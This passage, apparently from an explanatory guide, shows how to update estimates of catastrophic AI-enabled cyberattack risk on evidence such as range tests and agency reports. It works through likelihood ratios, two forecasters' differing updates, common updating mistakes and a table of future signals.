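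The evidence in the fourth row could support an update in either direction. According to OKdiario, attackers exploited two linked flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers, in late August. Researchers had working AI-made exploits within a day, and four days later an attacker who had probably used AI launched them against hundreds of organizations. But many of the attackers' methods are old. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports an NCSC finding that 88% of incidents at large organizations began with phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or exploitation of public-facing applications or remote services. Defenders already know how to make all four methods harder to use.

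The full range is probably too wide, since the true ratios are unlikely to be all at the low end of their rows or all at the high end. If the errors are unrelated, the usual method is to square the width of each row on a logarithmic scale, add the squares and take the square root. This narrows the combined ratio to between 1.2 and 3.9, and the estimate to between 1.1% and 3.4%. However, someone alarmed by the news will tend to choose high values in every row, so the errors are partly related and the right range lies between this narrower one and the full one.

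The starting estimate still matters more than anything that happened in the autumn. Plausible starting estimates range from 0.01% to 0.5% a year, a factor of 50, while the highest product in the table is about seven times the lowest.

### Two readers of the same result

Most of the spread in the table comes from the Zero Energy row, and readers can narrow it by checking what they expected beforehand. Suppose that in July 2026 two people wrote down the chance that a model would take over a hardened range with no planted route by the end of the year. Anna gave it 80%, because she had followed how quickly models were completing longer cyber tasks. Ben gave it 10%, in line with AISI's doubts that any 2026 model would solve Zero Energy.

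Both start at 0.9% and use the same ratios for the other three rows:

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the result if no catastrophe is coming | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of the result if one is coming | 88% | 30% |
| Ratio for Zero Energy | 1.1 | 3 |
| Ratio for all four rows | 0.8 to 2.1 | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| New estimate | 0.7% to 1.9% | 1.9% to 5.0% |

Anna could not have justified Ben's ratio, because hers would have been only 1.25 even if the result had been certain in every future with a catastrophe.

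Ben was more sceptical about AI but ends up more worried because both started at 0.9%, which would be unlikely if they agreed about the danger. Ben's numbers imply a risk of about 2.7% if models can do this and 0.7% if they can't. If Anna accepted both figures, her 80% would have put her at about 2.3% in July. The result would then have moved her to 2.7%, the same as Ben, with most of her update already made before the test.

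If Anna really started at 0.9%, she must think this capability adds little to the risk, perhaps because few attackers want destruction or victims usually recover. In that case, she and Ben disagree about the later steps between the capability and catastrophe, and further range tests won't settle that disagreement.

Ben should also have changed his 10% probability of success on a hardened range in response to news between July and December. He should have raised it on 7 August, when OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level, and lowered it in September, when Irregular found that the model's capabilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". If the probability stood at 25% by the end of November, the result could multiply his estimate by at most four, and he would already have made part of his update in August.

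### Common mistakes and how to notice them

- Readers count one advance twice when they update on several reports of it. The sign is that two entries in their notes lead back to the same model or evaluator. Andy Burnham's warning of a "tipping point" drew on AISI's research, according to ITPro, so it adds little for someone who has already counted AISI's results. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which combines evidence about AI consciousness, compares this to buying two newspapers that based their stories on the same wire report.

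- Some people move the threshold after the event. A sceptic may decide in December that only a test with live defenders ever mattered, or a worried reader may start calling a $100 billion loss a catastrophe. The sign is that the wording of the signal changed after the result came out. It is fine to add a harder test to the list, provided that the old one is scored as written. Someone who had specified a break-in from outside the network should not score Zero Energy as a success, because a router error let the models start from a better position.

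- Updating on headlines is easiest to notice from the timing, because the estimate changes before the reader has looked up what the investigators found. Otto's headline announced the "first fully automated AI cyberattack". Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* gives a narrower account, in which AI found and exploited flaws without human help, and reports that Google distinguished this from attacks that are autonomous at every stage. Both articles describe one document, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). The research review *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) describes a model in which people assume that everyone before them judged independently. They give far too much weight to the earliest views and become very confident in their mistakes.

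- A record in which every update is upward suggests that the reader is ignoring signals that failed to appear. Suppose someone watches ten independent signals, each with a 40% chance of appearing if the catastrophe is coming and a 20% chance if it is not. If three appear, counting only those would multiply the odds by 8. Each of the seven missing signals has a ratio of 0.75, and including them reduces the total to about 1.07, so the estimate should hardly change.

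- Treating a capability as an intention raises the estimate of an attacker's aims because of what a model can do. The sign is that the reader can't name a group that would use the capability for destruction, or give a reason why it would. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) finds that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile actors want. Accidents such as the Hugging Face breach need no hostile intention, so they require a separate estimate.

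### A record for future updates

The probabilities in the following record are invented placeholders for the reader's own. The planned update lists two multipliers for the odds, the first for if the signal appears and the second for if it does not.

| Signal | Source that will settle it | Probability given beforehand | Planned update | Date for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber reinsurance prices rise relative to property prices | Brokers' renewal reports | 30% | 1.3 or 0.9 | 31 January 2027 |
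| Investigators confirm an attack with almost no human involvement at any stage | Google or a national agency | 50% | 1.2 or 0.8 | 16 February 2027 |
| A model solves the next Zero Energy from outside the network | AISI | 60% | 1.3 or 0.5 | 31 December 2027 |
| An open-weight model solves the original Zero Energy | AISI | 75% | 1.2 or 0.4 | 31 December 2027 |
| Agents repeatedly beat a capable security team on patched networks | AISI or another independent tester | 10% | 4 or 0.7 | 31 December 2027 |
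| An AI-enabled event in 2027 costs over $100 billion | A loss estimator named in advance | 0.1% | 3 or no change | 30 June 2028 |
| AI-powered attacks hit UK critical infrastructure | NCSC | 85% | 1.1 or 0.5 | November 2028 |

Two of the dates come from official predictions. According to OKdiario, Google forecast in a November report that attacks with almost no human involvement would come within one to three months, and the NCSC warned the same month of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The "no" update for each of the three range tests applies only if someone has run that test.

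Each planned update applies only if its signal arrives alone, so whenever one signal appears, the remaining rows need new numbers. Keeping the old numbers beside the new ones lets readers still score the original forecast.

The scoring method also needs to be settled in advance. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the forecasts in AI 2027, a detailed scenario of AI progress they had helped write. They found that progress was running at 58% to 66% of the predicted pace when they grouped the quantitative predictions by category, 75% when they averaged the individual predictions, and 84% when they took the median. By July 2026, more data had raised their main figure from about 65% to about 75%, so a score is worth rechecking some months after it is first recorded.
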